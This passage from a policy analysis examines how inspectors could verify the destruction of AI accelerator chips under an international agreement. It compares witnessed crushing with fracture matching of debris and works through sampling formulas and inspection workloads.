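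A few elimination facilities would be easier to staff than hundreds of data centres, but owners would have to transport valuable chips to them. The verifier could instead take a press to the data centre. If testing and breaking each accelerator occupied the press for two minutes, a batch of 10,000 would take about 333 hours, or 42 eight-hour days. Testing eight accelerators at a time while they were still in their servers could make this pace realistic.

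Confidentiality should be easier to protect when hardware is retired than while it is in use, because the inspector does not need to see the owner's models or data and the owner can remove the storage drives first. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors near their nuclear weapons, and argues that states could accept similar access to AI hardware if inspection methods protected their secrets. This argument is weaker when the secret is a company's chip design, especially if inspectors want to take fragments away.

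A more serious weakness of storage is that old chips, though less competitive, still perform as many calculations as before. They would be just as useful for exceeding a fixed limit on training runs, such as the one in Scher and colleagues' draft. Storage would work better if the rule covered only the most advanced AI of the day, but somebody would still have to guard the chips for years.

The two proposals also differ greatly in the size of the violations they address. In calculating costs, Baker assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year, whereas keeping 17 H100s outside a monitored facility would break Scher and colleagues' rule. A system that reliably caught violations of the size Baker assumes could miss 100 diverted H100s.

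In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) later described six largely independent ways to check compliance, and warned that many of the technologies involved do not exist yet or have not been stress-tested. Three of the six depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. These need the least preparation and could expose a fake destruction that looked perfect on camera. They are more useful against schemes that need many accomplices. Diverting 100 chips might take only a few, since GEEP, Apple's recycler, blamed three employees for its much larger losses.

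### How many accelerators to check

A full identity test or a careful fracture match may be too slow for a whole batch, so inspectors might check a random sample. Suppose that a batch contains N accelerators, the owner has cheated on d of them, and the inspectors check n. Each false entry has a chance of about 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample. The chance that all d stay out, called β, is therefore about:

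β = (1 − n/N)<sup>d</sup>

Solving for n gives an approximation that is standard in nuclear inspections:

n = N(1 − β<sup>1/d</sup>)

If 100 of the entries for 10,000 accelerators are false, an inspector who wants a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one sets β at 0.05. The inspector then needs to make 10,000 × (1 − 0.05<sup>1/100</sup>) checks, or about 295.

This assumes that a check always exposes a false entry. If it does so only with probability q, the inspectors need more:

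n = (N/q)(1 − β<sup>1/d</sup>)

With q at one half, the number doubles to 590, or about 600 in round figures.

| False entries among 10,000 | Checks needed if each is perfect | Checks needed if each works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 60 |
| 100 | 295 | 590 |
| 17 | 1,616 | 3,231 |
| 1 | 9,500 | Impossible |

The number of checks needed depends much more on the proportion of false entries than on the size of the batch. If 1 per cent of a batch of 100,000 were false, the inspectors would need 299 checks, only four more than for a batch of 10,000. Sampling therefore works well against large-scale cheating but poorly against an owner who keeps just enough chips to break a strict rule.

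Baker applies a similar formula to all the world's chips. If there are 2.5 billion chips and a violation requires 10,000 to 100,000 of them, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 a year for a 90 per cent chance of detection. Baker roughly estimates that the direct costs of such inspections would be lower than, or broadly similar to, those of nuclear inspections.

If a check cannot detect the owner's method of cheating, the detection probability q is zero and no sample is large enough. Fracture matching has this weakness because it cannot detect an owner who fills the bags with matching halves of dead dies. The inspector would learn more from 295 identity tests on intact accelerators than from 10,000 perfect fracture matches.

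The figure of 600 also assumes that each check succeeds or fails independently. If the inspector's test cannot detect one of two kinds of substitute, and the owner is equally likely to have used either kind for all 100 substitutes, the chance of catching the owner cannot exceed 50 per cent. Every check will fail if the owner used the kind that the test misses. Using two different tests would help more than enlarging the sample.

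Sampling also cannot show what the owner will do later. If an inspector watched 295 accelerators being destroyed and then left, the owner could still keep some of the other 9,705. The owner should therefore present the whole batch and commit to a list of serial numbers before the inspector draws the sample. After testing the sample, the inspector must keep all 10,000 accelerators in view until the press has broken them.

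False alarms limit what inspectors can learn from a sample of fracture matches. At a false non-match rate of 1 per cent, they would expect about three failures in a sample of 295 bags even if every bag held matching halves. If the owner had put mismatched halves in 100 of the 10,000 bags, the inspectors would expect about six failures. The two results would often be hard to tell apart, so the inspectors would need another way to investigate each failure.

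A much smaller sample might be enough to deter someone cheating for profit. If 100 of 10,000 entries were false, about 41 error-free checks would give the one-in-three chance of detection that made cheating unprofitable in the earlier example.

### Comparing the arrangements

The table compares three arrangements for the batch of 10,000. In the combined arrangement, the inspectors watch each break, keep a labelled piece of each die and match a sample of the debris later. The times assume that two inspectors spend two minutes on each accelerator and that one fracture match takes an hour. Nobody has measured either duration for accelerators, so the times are only illustrative.

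| | Witnessed destruction | Matching debris afterwards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Strong if the accelerator works, weak if it is dead | None unless a fragment carries an identifier | Same as witnessing, with a labelled piece to check later |
| Completeness | Inspectors can check every part against a list | Inspectors see only the parts presented | Same as witnessing, but someone could remove parts before shredding |
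| Irreversibility | Inspectors see each die break | Inspectors can see which dies have broken | Same as witnessing |
| Count | One credit for each accelerator watched | Needs landmark corners, and shredding to prevent reuse | The kept piece prevents a second credit |
| Access | The owner's site throughout the work | The debris and a laboratory | The owner's site for the breaks, and the debris later |
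| Inspectors' time | About 670 hours | 10,000 hours, or 295 for a sample | About 960 hours |

For the planned retirement of working accelerators, witnessing the destruction is better than matching fragments in almost every respect. It proves more, and it would take far less time than matching every bag. Matching only a sample would take even less time, but it would not expose substituted dies. The main argument against witnessing is that some owners will not want foreign inspectors or their cameras on site for weeks.

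If inspectors can watch a shredder destroy everything on the same day, matching fragments adds almost nothing. The combined arrangement makes sense when the shredder is elsewhere or will not be available for months.

### Where matching helps most

Matching can make up for a gap in custody only if the dies were broken before the gap. Suppose the cameras fail overnight after a press has broken 6,000 of the 10,000 processor dies. The 4,000 working accelerators have no broken edges to compare, so the inspectors would have to test them again. For the other 6,000, they could match a sample of the debris to the pieces they had kept, then check that the memory stacks were still attached. Without those pieces, they could not rule out that someone had replaced the debris with older scrap and taken the memory.

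Matching can also help when inspectors arrive after the hardware has been destroyed. After a data-centre fire, an owner might report 200 destroyed accelerators and show inspectors a heap of broken packages. Counting landmark corners would quickly give a minimum number of dies. Matching could then show whether a fragment without such a corner belonged to a die already counted or might be from another. Burnt or melted edges would reduce the number of usable comparisons, and inspectors would still need serial numbers or another identifier to connect the debris to the register.

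In a dispute about past destruction, the fragments may be the only physical evidence, so a few matches could be valuable even if most of the debris was unusable. If an owner claimed to have destroyed separate batches at two sites, and a fragment from one site fitted a fragment from the other, someone must have moved part of that die. Such a match could reveal the kind of seeding that UNSCOM alleged in Iraq. Finding no match between the sites would not clear the owner, since the moved pieces might not share an edge with those left behind.

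Inspectors at an old site should take height maps or casts of important fragments on their first visit. They could then recognise a fragment that turned up elsewhere, or show exactly what had gone missing. In Iraq, a warhead and a nozzle went missing between 1992 and 1996. Silicon should survive burial better than steel, which rusts, but shifting soil and careless digging could still chip its edges.

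Owners retiring accelerators now, before any register exists, could make a future dispute easier to settle by keeping dated video, a list of serial numbers and ECIDs, and one labelled corner from each processor die.
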